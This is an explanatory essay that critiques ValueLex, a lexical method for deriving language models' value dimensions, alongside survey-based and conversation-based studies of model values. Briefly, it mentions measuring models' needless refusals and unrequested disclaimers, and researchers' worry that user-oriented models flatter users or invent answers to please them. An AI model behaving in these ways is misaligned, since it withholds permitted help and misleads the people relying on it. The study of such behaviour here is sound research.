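# ValueLex: a lexical method for deriving language models' own value systems

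## Human value theories and the lexical hypothesis

ValueLex is a method for finding out which values large language models express and how those values group together, without assuming that the results will match any human list. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked more than 30 models for words describing their values and sorted the words into three dimensions: Competence, Character and Integrity. They concluded that models have a "structured, albeit non-human, value system".

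ValueLex's procedure comes from personality psychology, where researchers have spent decades searching dictionaries for words that describe traits. Its main standard of comparison is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which draws little on dictionaries.

### From dictionaries to dimensions

The lexical hypothesis is the assumption that differences that matter to a group become part of its language, and that the most important are expressed as single words. For example, English speakers have long needed to distinguish people who keep promises from people who don't, and English has the word "reliable". On this view, a dictionary is a rough inventory of human traits, with the advantage that nobody compiled it to suit a theory of personality. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert applied the idea by searching an unabridged English dictionary and listing nearly 18,000 terms for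 describing people. Later researchers reduced such lists to the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps researchers usually follow when they apply the lexical hypothesis to values. Researchers first collect candidate words from dictionaries and thesauruses, then remove synonyms and ambiguous or rare terms. People rate themselves on each remaining word, and sometimes their peers rate them too. Finally, the researchers run a factor analysis on the ratings.

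Factor analysis explains the correlations among many variables by a few underlying factors. Suppose 500 people rate how important six things are to them: honesty, sincerity, truthfulness, wealth, status and influence. Any two of the first three correlate at .64, any two of the last three at .49, and pairs with one word from each group at about zero. Two factors reproduce this pattern. A word's loading on a factor is here the correlation between its ratings and the factor, and multiplying two words' loadings on the same factor gives the correlation between the words. The first three words each load .8 on the first factor (.8 × .8 = .64), and the last three each load .7 on the second (.7 × .7 = .49). The square of a loading is the share of variation in a word's ratings that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for the first three words and 49% for the last three.

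Researchers still have to choose how many factors to keep and what to call them. "Honesty", for example, is a researcher's interpretation of what the words in the first group share. Factor analysis also relies on differences between respondents. If all 500 people gave honesty the top mark, the word would correlate with nothing and drop out of the analysis, however much everyone cared about it.

Lexical studies of human values find recognisable factors, but not a fixed set. Aavik and Allik (2002) had people rate themselves on 78 Estonian value words and found factors of benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization. All six were interrelated and loaded on a single higher-order factor, perhaps in part because some people rate everything as important. *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle* (De Raad, Morales-Vives and colleagues, 2016) compared three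 lists: 641 Dutch value words rated by 634 people, 496 Austrian words rated by 456, and 566 Spanish words rated by 532. To compare the factors, the researchers translated the lists into English and used the words that each pair of languages shared. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* reports 168 shared items for the Dutch and Austrian lists and extracts every solution from one factor to eight, so the number of value dimensions found in a language depends partly on how many factors the analyst chooses to extract.

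### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, derived ten broad values from three universal requirements of human life: meeting the biological needs of individuals, coordinating social interaction, and keeping groups alive and well. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and have an order of priority that characterises each person. The ten values fall into four higher-order groups, which form two opposed pairs.

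| Higher-order group | Values | Emphasis | Opposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, partly hedonism | Independent thought and action, readiness for change | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restriction, preserving the past | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement, partly hedonism | One's own interests, success and dominance over others | Self-transcendence |
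| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare and interests of others | Self-enhancement |

Schwartz sets the ten values around a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement share a motivation, so one act can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict: the pursuit of power tends to cut against universalism, and hedonism sits badly with tradition. People do pursue opposed values, Schwartz notes, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. All this makes the theory a claim about structure as well as a list. In people's ratings, two values should correlate less the further apart they sit on the circle, and anyone with survey data can check. (Biedma and colleagues deny that the value dimensions of models conflict in this way.)

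Much of the survey data comes from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read 40 short descriptions of fictional people and rate on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them (*Teaching Values to Machines*, 2026). Data from 82 countries, gathered with this and other methods, support the theory, though unevenly. Strack and Dobewall quote an earlier conclusion, which Schwartz co-wrote, that the circular model "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies".

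Critics of theory-driven value systems complain that these can be no broader than the theorist's own view of what people care about, and De Raad's group suggested that the lexical approach might overcome such problems. Schwartz, in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), largely dismissed the problems and pointed to links between the group's factors and his own theory. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues answered him point by point in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (2017). The Estonian study gives some support to both sides, since its six factors only partly matched Schwartz's categories but his two broad dimensions underlay them.

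Biedma and colleagues acknowledge that research on human values started from theory and did not rely on the lexical hypothesis. They adopt the hypothesis for models anyway, arguing that a model gets its beliefs and preferences only from training text, where words such as "fairness" and "efficiency" already express values. They do not test this assumption. The human version of the hypothesis rests on a different argument, that communities coin words for the differences they need to talk about, whereas models learn their vocabulary from human text. A model's choice of value words can show which parts of that vocabulary its training made prominent. Those might be the model's priorities, or they might only reflect how people write about AI assistants.

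The other human value system in the ValueLex paper is Moral Foundations Theory, in which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph trace moral judgment to five innate foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

### Do human questionnaires work on models?

A simpler method would be to give a model Schwartz's questionnaire and score the answers. Researchers still do this on a large scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports about 31.8 million queries to 106 models and uses Schwartz's ten values as its framework. Biedma and colleagues questioned this practice in 2024, citing evidence that models tend towards agreement and that their personality scores change with the wording of the prompt. Later work has provided much stronger evidence for those doubts.

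A human test used on language models needs measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the underlying trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write this condition as F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, y for its level and g for the group. If the condition fails, the same score from a person and from a model may not mean the same thing. A common check is to compare factor loadings, since an item that measures the same trait in both groups should load on it about equally.

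The worked example is a Big Five item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, it loads at .60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains about 36% of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, or about 6%, and the item did not reach .3 on any of the other four traits either. Eighteen of the test's 60 items had to be dropped before the analysis because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. The example covers one item and one old model, and it uses repeated runs in place of a population, so it illustrates the failure but does not measure it well.

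*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares the answers of 56 models with those of large human samples on 29 instruments covering personality and risk-taking. The comparison relies on items that point in opposite directions. Agreement with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, while agreement with "I keep my cool" counts against it. An anxious person accepts the first and rejects the second, but a respondent who merely favours the high end of the scale accepts both. If θ is the trait, b the bias and m the midpoint of the scale, a respondent's expected average is θ + b on the forward items and 2m − θ + b on the reversed ones. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so a negative correlation means that traits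 account for most of the differences between respondents, and a positive one means that bias does.

The correlations for the Big Five ranged from −.69 to −.82 among 20,993 people and from +.61 to +.81 among the models. Response bias explained 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

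The bias can also make a poor test look like a good one. On instruments whose items all or nearly all point the same way, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the items barely correlated and alpha was negative. More capable models showed less bias. It was about half as large on average in proprietary models as in open-weight ones, but even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 produced noticeably different profiles depending on which half of the items the researchers scored.

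Meyer and colleagues did not test value questionnaires. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has the risky design, with no reversed items, but the usual scoring subtracts each respondent's average rating, which removes a uniform lean to one end of the scale. More direct evidence comes from the STONIC benchmark. Its developers compared models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire with the values in the same models' free-text responses to everyday situations and found a median rank correlation of .04 (n = 14), according to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found that 17 models' scores on the standard questionnaire for Moral Foundations Theory were at best weakly related to the moral advice the models gave.

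Models are not uniquely unsuited to surveys, since invariance often fails between human groups too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that value scores from the World Values Survey are not comparable outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A short form of Schwartz's questionnaire holds up better, and several survey researchers consider strict invariance too demanding a standard. But those disputes concern how well a test works across countries. The failure in the models that Meyer and colleagues studied is more serious, because the correlation that should be strongly negative was strongly positive.

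Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop borrowing human tests and build new ones around the dimensions on which models actually differ. This is the general argument for ValueLex, which had appeared two years earlier. They add that nobody has settled whether a model counts as an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. A factor analysis of models depends on both answers.

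A test designed for language models can still fail to reflect how they behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The responses yielded five factors, all with an alpha of at least .93. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same five traits. The models' self-reports correlated with those ratings at .09 on average. Only verbosity had a noticeably higher correlation, at .40, and even that figure is uncertain with so few models. The raters were not simply guessing, since their scores correlated at .51 with those of a panel of AI judges. Dropping the human vocabulary therefore removes one source of error, but a model's description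 of itself may still have little to do with its behaviour. ValueLex is open to the same problem because its word lists come from asking models to name their own values.

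## Word lists: how the three value dimensions were derived

To collect value words, Biedma and colleagues questioned 32 models: seven base models, two with instruction tuning only, and 23 aligned models, including GPT-4, Gemini and the chat versions of LLaMA 2. They ran each model under several sampling settings and counted every combination of model and settings as a respondent, for a reported total of 525.

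The temperature and top-p settings affect how a model picks each next word from its calculated probabilities. Suppose a model is about to name a value, with a probability of .50 for "accuracy", .30 for "honesty", .15 for "kindness" and .05 for "freedom". A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities become .68, .25, .06 and .01, so "accuracy" comes up more often. Top-p keeps only as many of the most probable words as it takes to reach a total of at least p. With a top-p of 0.7 and a temperature of 1, only "accuracy" and "honesty" remain, with probabilities rescaled to .625 and .375.

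### One answer, step by step

One respondent in the paper is GPT-3.5-turbo with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers ask it to "give words that best describe your value system", and it lists accuracy, objectivity, efficiency and fairness. Every respondent received 15 prompts of this kind, several times each. Another reads: "As an LLM, which virtues would you hold in the highest regard?" (LLM stands for large language model.)

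The next step is to extract the value words, which is easy here because the answer is already a list. For wordier answers, Biedma and colleagues used matching rules together with GPT-4 to identify the words that name values.

Factor analysis then groups words that tend to appear together. Suppose 60 of 100 answers contain "accuracy", 50 contain "efficiency" and 40 contain both. If the words were unrelated, about 30 answers would contain both. The usual correlation for such yes-or-no data is (.40 − .60 × .50) / √(.60 × .40 × .50 × .50), or .41. A table of these correlations for every pair of words is enough to extract factors. Biedma and colleagues chose the number of factors by their eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each factor accounts for. A factor with an eigenvalue of 5 accounts for as much variation as five unrelated words would. Many researchers keep every factor with an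 eigenvalue above 1, but the paper gives no cutoff.

The researchers then regrouped the words by meaning. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm places K centres among the words, assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Finally, GPT-4 named the groups. From the example answer, "accuracy" and "efficiency" ended up under Competence and "fairness" under Integrity. (The published samples do not show where "objectivity" went.)

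In total, the respondents produced 43,884 words, which came down to 197 unique terms in three dimensions, each with two subdimensions.

| Dimension | Subdimension | Sample words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent | accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| Competence | User-Oriented | helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | friendliness, empathetic |
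| Character | Idealistic | altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional | confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
| Integrity | Ethical | unbiased, justice |

Some of these words, such as "completeness" and "informative", describe a good answer more than a standard for choosing between actions. The list also keeps near-duplicates, such as "empathy" and "empathetic", that researchers would normally have removed from a lexical study of humans. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for evaluating models' values, nevertheless includes the taxonomy under the name "LLMs' Unique Value System". Xiaoyuan Yi of the ValueLex team helped to develop the platform.

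A more serious problem is that the two grouping steps use different evidence. Factor analysis uses the models' answers, while k-means uses embeddings, which come from text in general and would put "kindness" near "patience" even if no model had listed them together. Biedma and colleagues do not report how much the clustering changed the groups from factor analysis. The three dimensions might therefore describe how models combine value words, or they might mainly describe which of those words have similar meanings in English.

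Factor loadings would help to settle this, but the paper contains none, so readers can't check whether "accuracy" belongs more clearly to Competence than to Integrity, or how much of the variation the three dimensions together capture. The paper also gives no reliability figure, such as Cronbach's alpha, for any dimension. Ye and colleagues published both kinds of figure for the value system they built a year later.

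### What base models list

Biedma and colleagues also ran the procedure on the base models alone. The 183 respondents produced 11,652 words, 564 of them unique, which fell into four dimensions that closely resemble Schwartz's four higher-order groups. The base models' vocabulary was very different from that of the aligned models. When the researchers prompted a base version of LLaMA to list its values, it produced family, happiness, work, money, health, faith, religion, friends and "cherish". The aligned model Baichuan gave respect, accuracy, fairness, kindness and efficiency.

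Biedma and colleagues conclude that base models absorb human values from their training text and that later training shifts them towards what people expect of an AI system. The second conclusion is convincing as a claim about vocabulary. Words such as "professionalism" and "user-friendly" replace words such as "marriage" and "religion", and the change is too large for the details of the analysis to explain.

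Base models may not have human values to begin with. A base model continues text plausibly, and a text that starts with a request to list one's values is probably by or for a person, so "family" and "faith" are likely continuations. An aligned model has learned to answer as an assistant, so it lists an assistant's values. On this reading, the two word lists differ because they describe different speakers, and the base model's list is no better evidence of its own priorities than a character's dialogue is of the novelist's.

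The resemblance to Schwartz's theory is also weaker evidence than it looks. Four labels in the base models' diagram, self-transcendence, conservation, openness to change and self-enhancement, are the names of his four higher-order values. But GPT-4 supplied the labels, and its training data surely included Schwartz's theory. It could easily have given a familiar name to a cluster containing "religion" and "family". The grouping may be real, but the names aren't independent evidence for it.

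The numbers of unique words are harder still to compare. In their main text, Biedma and colleagues present the 197 terms as the result for all models, but in an appendix they attribute them to aligned models. The appendix is probably more accurate, because a list that included the base models' 564 words would have at least 564 terms unless it had been heavily filtered. Ye and colleagues reused the ValueLex data from fine-tuned models and counted 5,151 values, 745 of them unique. Neither paper explains how 745 relates to 197. If filtering accounts for the difference, the claim that base models have the more varied vocabulary holds only if their 564 words went through the same filter.

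Four of the seven base models, two sizes each of Baichuan and LLaMA 2, have chat versions among the 32 models. Comparing each with its own chat version would have been a cleaner test of later training, because it would have held model family and size constant. Biedma and colleagues pooled the models instead, so some of the contrast could come from differences between families.

### The prompts and the respondents

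The researchers address the respondent as an LLM or a language model in eight of the 15 prompts, and ask about "your responses" or "your operational framework" in four others. The other three contain no obvious reference to the respondent's work. In one of those, the researchers ask what the respondent's value system would be "if you were to have one".

Such wording could produce much of the result. If researchers asked nurses which values they hold as nurses, the nurses would mention patience, confidentiality and competence, and a factor analysis might well find the structure of nursing ethics in their answers. Their views on family, money or religion would be missing because nobody had asked about them. A language model has no life outside its work, so its values as an LLM may be all there is to ask about. Even then, the lists lack human concerns partly because of how the question was worded.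 Comparing answers to the eight prompts with those to the three neutral ones would show how much the wording matters, but Biedma and colleagues report no such comparison.

The prompts also make it hard to test the hypothesis behind the method. Biedma and colleagues assume that a model's important values are encoded as single words in its "internal parameter space", but they examined only the models' output, not their parameters. Most of the prompts were requests for words, terms or values, so the single-word answers are little evidence of how a model stores its values.

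Temperature and top-p can make unlikely words more or less frequent, but they can't change the order of words by likelihood. In the example above, "accuracy" stays ahead of "honesty", and "honesty" ahead of "kindness", at every temperature. Any of the 525 respondents that share a model therefore rank possible words in the same order at each step and differ only in how randomly they choose among them. Ye and colleagues make the same objection from experience with models, arguing that sampling settings do not steer a model towards particular values.

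This reduces the amount of evidence. The 525 respondents come from 32 models, or about 16 per model. Survey researchers estimate the effective size of such a clustered sample as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of respondents, m the number in each cluster and ρ the correlation between members of the same cluster. The formula is for averages, so it is only a rough guide here. The paper gives no value for ρ. If ρ were 0, the sample would be equivalent to 525 independent respondents. If it were .8, the equivalent would be about 39, and if it were 1, 32. Even 32 may be too high, since three of the models are versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and four are from the company Mistral.

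ValueLex has too little data for a factor analysis of 197 words. It has 2.7 data points per word if every respondent counts in full. Ye and colleagues required at least five per variable for their own analysis, which would mean 985 here.

Instead, the researchers gave each of 33 models 21 different instructions, such as to answer as an assistant that desires "being ambitious and successful", which produced 693 subjects. These subjects express different values, but the researchers built in much of that variation by hand, because most of the instructions take their values from Schwartz's theory. It isn't obvious that we learn more about the models' own values this way than by resampling.

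### Values missing from the lists

A direct question may also miss values that a model expresses in other settings. Ye and colleagues compared the ValueLex words with Schwartz's ten values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. No word on the list reached the cutoff of .53 for Achievement, Self-Direction or Hedonism.

All three appeared when Ye and colleagues instead asked for advice on practical situations. For Achievement, they cite encouragement to take a challenging course for the sake of a career. Their examples of Hedonism include the belief that "art should bring joy rather than financial stress". They explain the gap with two ideas from human psychology: people present themselves in socially acceptable ways, and they may not recognise a value in themselves until a situation brings it out.

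A simpler explanation is that ValueLex asked what the model values for itself, while Ye and colleagues recorded what it recommends to others. A model that advises someone to enjoy their art shows concern for that person's enjoyment, but this doesn't make the model a hedonist. Questions about careers also tend to bring up achievement, whoever answers them. Whether a value counts as missing depends on the cutoff, too. Biedma and colleagues saw elements of Achievement in their Competence dimension, and "freedom", one of their Idealistic words, is close to what Schwartz means by self-direction. Still, the finding shows that the word lists are a poor guide to the range of values in a model's advice.

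Real conversations provide much more evidence on this. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in February 2025. A Claude model removed those that called mainly for facts, leaving 308,210. Another then read each conversation and described the values in Claude's replies in one to four words each. The study inferred values from the replies instead of asking Claude what it valued, and counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a reply.

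The result was 3,307 distinct values. The researchers grouped them much as Biedma and colleagues had, with embeddings, k-means and names from a language model, but without factor analysis and with a manual check of every group. At the top are five domains:

| Domain | Share of value expressions | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Quality, efficiency and results |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic and rigour |
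| Social | 21.4% | Relationships and community |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy and wellbeing |

The most common individual values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These are close to the vocabulary of ValueLex's Competence and Integrity dimensions, even though users in these conversations were mostly asking for help with unrelated tasks. The emphasis on competent service in the word lists is therefore unlikely to come only from prompts that begin "As an LLM".

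The rest of the taxonomy includes many values that are not among the ValueLex words, such as "healthy boundaries", which is typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy", which is typical of discussions of controversial events. Huang and colleagues found equivalents for all of Schwartz's values, including those that Ye and colleagues could not find in ValueLex. They also found rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", that a model is unlikely to name when asked to list its principles. These rare values helped them identify possible attempts to get around Claude's safeguards.

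But 3,307 isn't directly comparable with 197, because the number of distinct values depends heavily on how freely the labels can vary. Of the four sources that Ye and colleagues combined, the ValueLex answers have the fewest values in total but the most distinct ones. This is because the values from the other three sources came from a single labelling model, which tends to reuse the same terms.

The results also depend on what counts as a value. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks a chatbot for shorter product titles for artificial food, and the chatbot's replies are labelled with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When the researchers asked only for values the chatbot had stated outright, the answer was "none". They also acknowledge that a prayer written at a user's request might count as religious devotion. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted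 values in 98.8% of 80 conversations, but they had already seen the labels they were checking, and the researchers did not measure whether reviewers agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues describe their results as patterns in observable responses and make no claim about a model's intrinsic properties. Biedma and colleagues go further and describe their words as distilled from values encoded in the models' parameters.

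Other researchers at Anthropic have since taken pairs of the 3,307 values, written scenarios in which a model can't easily satisfy both, and compared how twelve leading models responded.

A July 2026 follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, comes closest to repeating ValueLex's co-occurrence step on a large scale. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had a Claude model mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations with three newer Claude models. They then settled on four axes that best summarise which values appear together: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. None of these is Competence, Character or Integrity, although warmth overlaps somewhat with Character.

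The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* explains that this is the variation left after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, four axes would capture about 1.2%. Biedma and colleagues give no comparable percentage for their three dimensions.

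## Sentence completions: how individual models were scored

Biedma and colleagues used the word lists to derive a set of dimensions for models as a group. To score each model on those dimensions, they used a sentence-completion test, in which the model receives the start of a sentence, such as "My greatest worry is", and writes the rest. They adapted the test from the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, which Julian Rotter and Janet Rafferty published in 1950 to screen high-school and college students for maladjustment.

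### Projective tests and their record

Rotter's blank is a projective test. Such tests present people with something ambiguous, such as an inkblot or an unfinished sentence, and let them respond in many ways. People's personalities and experiences influence how they resolve the ambiguity, so a psychologist tries to learn about the person from the response. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb accept that this influence exists in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (2000). Supporters of projective tests go further and argue that the tests get past people's defences and reveal conflicts that a questionnaire would miss.

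The evidence for that is poor. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb reviewed inkblots, storytelling and figure drawing, and found support for only a few of the scores that psychologists derive from them. They thought that at most two other projective tests had enough evidence for routine clinical use. One is a sentence-completion test, but not Rotter's blank. It measures psychological maturity and has its own scoring manual. Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, called the review slanted, though they were mainly defending a storytelling test.

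Rotter's blank has 40 stems. A scorer rates each completion by how much conflict it expresses, and a high total suggests maladjustment. Holaday, Smith and Sherry (2000), in *Sentence Completion Tests*, report agreement between scorers of .44 to .91 and correlations of .38 to .54 between the same people's scores six months to three years apart. People can change a lot in three years, so the correlations over time don't necessarily mean the test is unreliable. But the scores correlated at only .20 to .39 with clinicians' judgments of how disturbed people were, so they explain at most about 15% of the variation in those judgments. The cutoff for maladjustment also has problems. When Ames and Riggio (1995), in *Use of the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank with adolescent populations*, applied it to 504 students, it classified 55% of the high school students and over 40% of the college students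 as maladjusted.

Researchers have had more success using the same blank for other purposes. In *Reading Personality*, raters judged three personality traits from people's completions, with reliabilities of .79 to .84. Their ratings of one trait, psychoticism, were more closely related to outside measures than people's own questionnaire answers were. Completions can therefore carry information about people, but each scoring method needs to be checked against something outside the test. Biedma and colleagues changed the stems, the scoring, the purpose and the kind of respondent, so the human studies provide little evidence for or against their version.

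### The ValueLex version

Biedma and colleagues expanded the 40 stems to 50. Some could appear in a test for people, such as "I regret...", "My nerves..." and "I secretly...". Others make sense only for a language model ("Other LLMs...") or concern topics that often come up in discussions of AI ("Misinformation...", "Bias can..."). Each model completed every stem several times under several sampling settings. GPT-4 then rated every completion on every value dimension from 0 to 6, where 0 means that the completion conflicts with the value, 3 that it is neutral and 6 that it agrees. The researchers divided the ratings by 6 and averaged them:

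w_i = (1 / (|S| × |Θ| × M)) × Σ_s Σ_θ Σ_m φ(y_sθm, v_i)

Here w_i is a model's score on dimension v_i, |S| is the number of stems, |Θ| is the number of sampling settings, and M is the number of completions for each stem and setting. A single completion is y_sθm, and φ is its rating divided by 6. For example, if three completions are rated 6, 3 and 4 for Competence, dividing by 6 gives 1, .5 and .67, and the average is .72. A model whose completions were all neutral would score .5.

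Biedma and colleagues chose this test because they hoped it would capture implicit values that questionnaires miss, and because base models, which only continue text, can take it. But 24 of the 50 stems contain "I", "me" or "my", so a model is still describing itself in about half of the test. Its completions come from the same training as its word lists, and the researchers offer no evidence that it has hidden values that unfinished sentences would reveal but direct questions would not.

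One example from the paper shows how hard the completions are to interpret. Tulu 2, which had only instruction tuning, completed "I..." by saying it likes to spend its free time reading and learning new things. GPT-4 could reasonably count this as support for knowledge. But a model has no free time, and the sentence reads more like a person's self-description than a report of the model's priorities.

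To check GPT-4's ratings, the researchers rated a small set of completions themselves and calculated the quadratic weighted kappa between their ratings and GPT-4's. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which can be high. If two raters each give a neutral 3 to a random 90% of completions, they will agree on at least 81% of all completions on average. The quadratic version also squares the gap between the two ratings, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

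κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

If the average squared gap were 0.6 and chance alone would produce 3.0, kappa would be 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.8. Biedma and colleagues report this value, which indicates good agreement. But they don't say how many completions they rated, and they give only one overall figure, so GPT-4 might have been much better at recognising Competence than Character. GPT-4 was also one of the models under test and rated its own completions, although it can't have favoured itself much on Character, where it did poorly.

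Kappa measures only how well raters agree about a text. Two raters can agree that a sentence praises honesty without learning whether the model that wrote it is honest. Researchers who design sentence completion tests for people usually check more than agreement between raters. For example, *An intelligent agent for sentence completion test* (2025) reports a retest reliability of .93 for a depression test and compares it with an established questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory. ValueLex has no retest figure for its scores and no outside measure of a model's values to compare them with.

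### The 2024 scores

Biedma and colleagues published the scores as charts, without a table or margins of error, so only the broad pattern is usable. Models generally scored highest on Competence, especially its Self-Competent subdimension. Base models scored close to neutral on all six subdimensions. Instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher on all six, and aligned models scored higher still. Larger models scored higher on Self-Competent and slightly lower on the rest.

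Scores also differed between developers. Mistral's models and Tulu leaned towards Competence, and Baichuan leaned towards Integrity. GPT-4 scored lower on Character than on the other two dimensions. The LLaMA versions varied widely on Competence and Integrity, but all scored fairly low on Character. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Biedma and colleagues conclude from the base models' neutral scores that these models have no significant value orientation, but irrelevant text would produce the same scores. The base version of LLaMA 2, for example, completed "I..." with a question about upgrading a computer's memory. This has nothing to do with Competence, Character or Integrity, so the natural rating is 3. A model that wrote only about computer parts would therefore get the same .5 as a model that supported a value in half of its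 completions and opposed it in the other half. The conclusion also fits badly with the base models' word lists, which were full of family, faith and money. The six subdimensions cover few of those values, so a base model could write about them at length and still score as neutral.

The evidence on training and size is limited. Only two of the researchers' 32 models, both sizes of Tulu 2, had instruction tuning alone, so the evidence for any general effect of instruction tuning comes from one family. The researchers have no parameter count for 11 of the models, and the large models come from different developers than many of the small ones. Comparing sizes within one family, such as the chat versions of LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, would be more convincing.

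Biedma and colleagues suggest that Self-Competent scores rise in larger models because training on more data steers them towards better performance. Larger models also write more relevant and fluent completions, which could raise their scores without any change in priorities. That wouldn't explain why the other scores fell, though a short completion about accuracy has little room to express kindness as well.

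### How the choice of stems affects the scores

The researchers chose stems partly for their potential to elicit responses on all the dimensions they had already found. Ten of the 50 stems share a root with a value word printed in the paper, including "Knowledge to me is...", "Feeling empathy...", "Being transparent..." and "Patriotism is...". It's unsurprising if models then write about those values. This is a sensible way to measure dimensions that are already well established, but it can't independently confirm them. If a model had a strong value outside the taxonomy, it wouldn't show up in the scores.

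The stems also affect which dimension scores highest. Suppose that 20 of the 50 stems lead naturally to Competence and 10 to Character, and that a model scores 6 on a dimension when the stem leads to it and 3 otherwise. Its average for Competence is (20 × 6 + 30 × 3) / 50 = 4.2, which becomes .70. For Character it is (10 × 6 + 40 × 3) / 50 = 3.6, or .60. The model seems to prefer Competence, even though it supported both values equally whenever they came up.

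Psychologists normally compare each score with the typical score on the same scale, but Biedma and colleagues compare raw scores across dimensions. Their first finding, that the models emphasize Competence, is therefore one of the least secure. Differences between models on the same dimension are easier to trust because every model completed the same stems.

### The same dimensions with newer models

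The team behind *Value Compass Benchmarks* scored 33 newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the six ValueLex subdimensions. They dropped the sentence stems. In their view, questionnaires and multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows about values and not whether it acts on them. As evidence, they report that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did implausibly well on moral-judgment questions and a moral questionnaire, but much worse on open-ended prompts. (Some of the drop could simply mean that the open-ended prompts were harder.)

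On the platform, a language model writes the test prompts. The researchers optimise it to write prompts that bring out values, unlike factual science questions, and that make the models' answers differ as much as possible. When a new model comes out, they generate new prompts. A system called CLAVE scores the replies. A large model first picks out general ideas, such as encouraging people to succeed, and a smaller, fine-tuned model then matches these ideas to values.

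According to a findings report from Value Compass Benchmarks, the models scored higher on User-Oriented than Self-Competent, Social than Idealistic, and Ethical than Professional. The 2024 paper had stressed Self-Competent. The platform's researchers worry that models so strongly oriented towards users might flatter them or make up answers to please them. That concern is reasonable, but a high User-Oriented score is not evidence of either behaviour.

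Newer models may put users first more often than the models of 2024 did, but changes in the prompts or the scoring could also have produced the reversal. Stems such as "My mind..." encourage a model to write about itself, which should favour Self-Competent, while realistic questions encourage useful answers, which should favour User-Oriented. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the old stems to newer models or the new prompts to older ones. The team gave open-ended prompts to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but the published comparison covers only Moral Foundations Theory. Scores from different versions of the platform are also hard to compare, because the prompts change with the models.

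The findings report also states that models' values correlate with their practical behaviour, though it describes the correlations found so far as weak. Its main example is a prompt that compares hands-on learning with traditional teaching. o3-mini, which scores high on Self-Direction and Stimulation, favours hands-on learning, while DeepSeek-R1, which scores high on Conformity, favours standardised instruction. But the value scores come from replies to prompts like this one, so the example comes close to comparing a measure with itself.

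### Self-description and behaviour

A stronger test would compare models' self-descriptions with independent ratings of their behavior. Contreras's study of 25 models made this comparison and found an average correlation of only .09.

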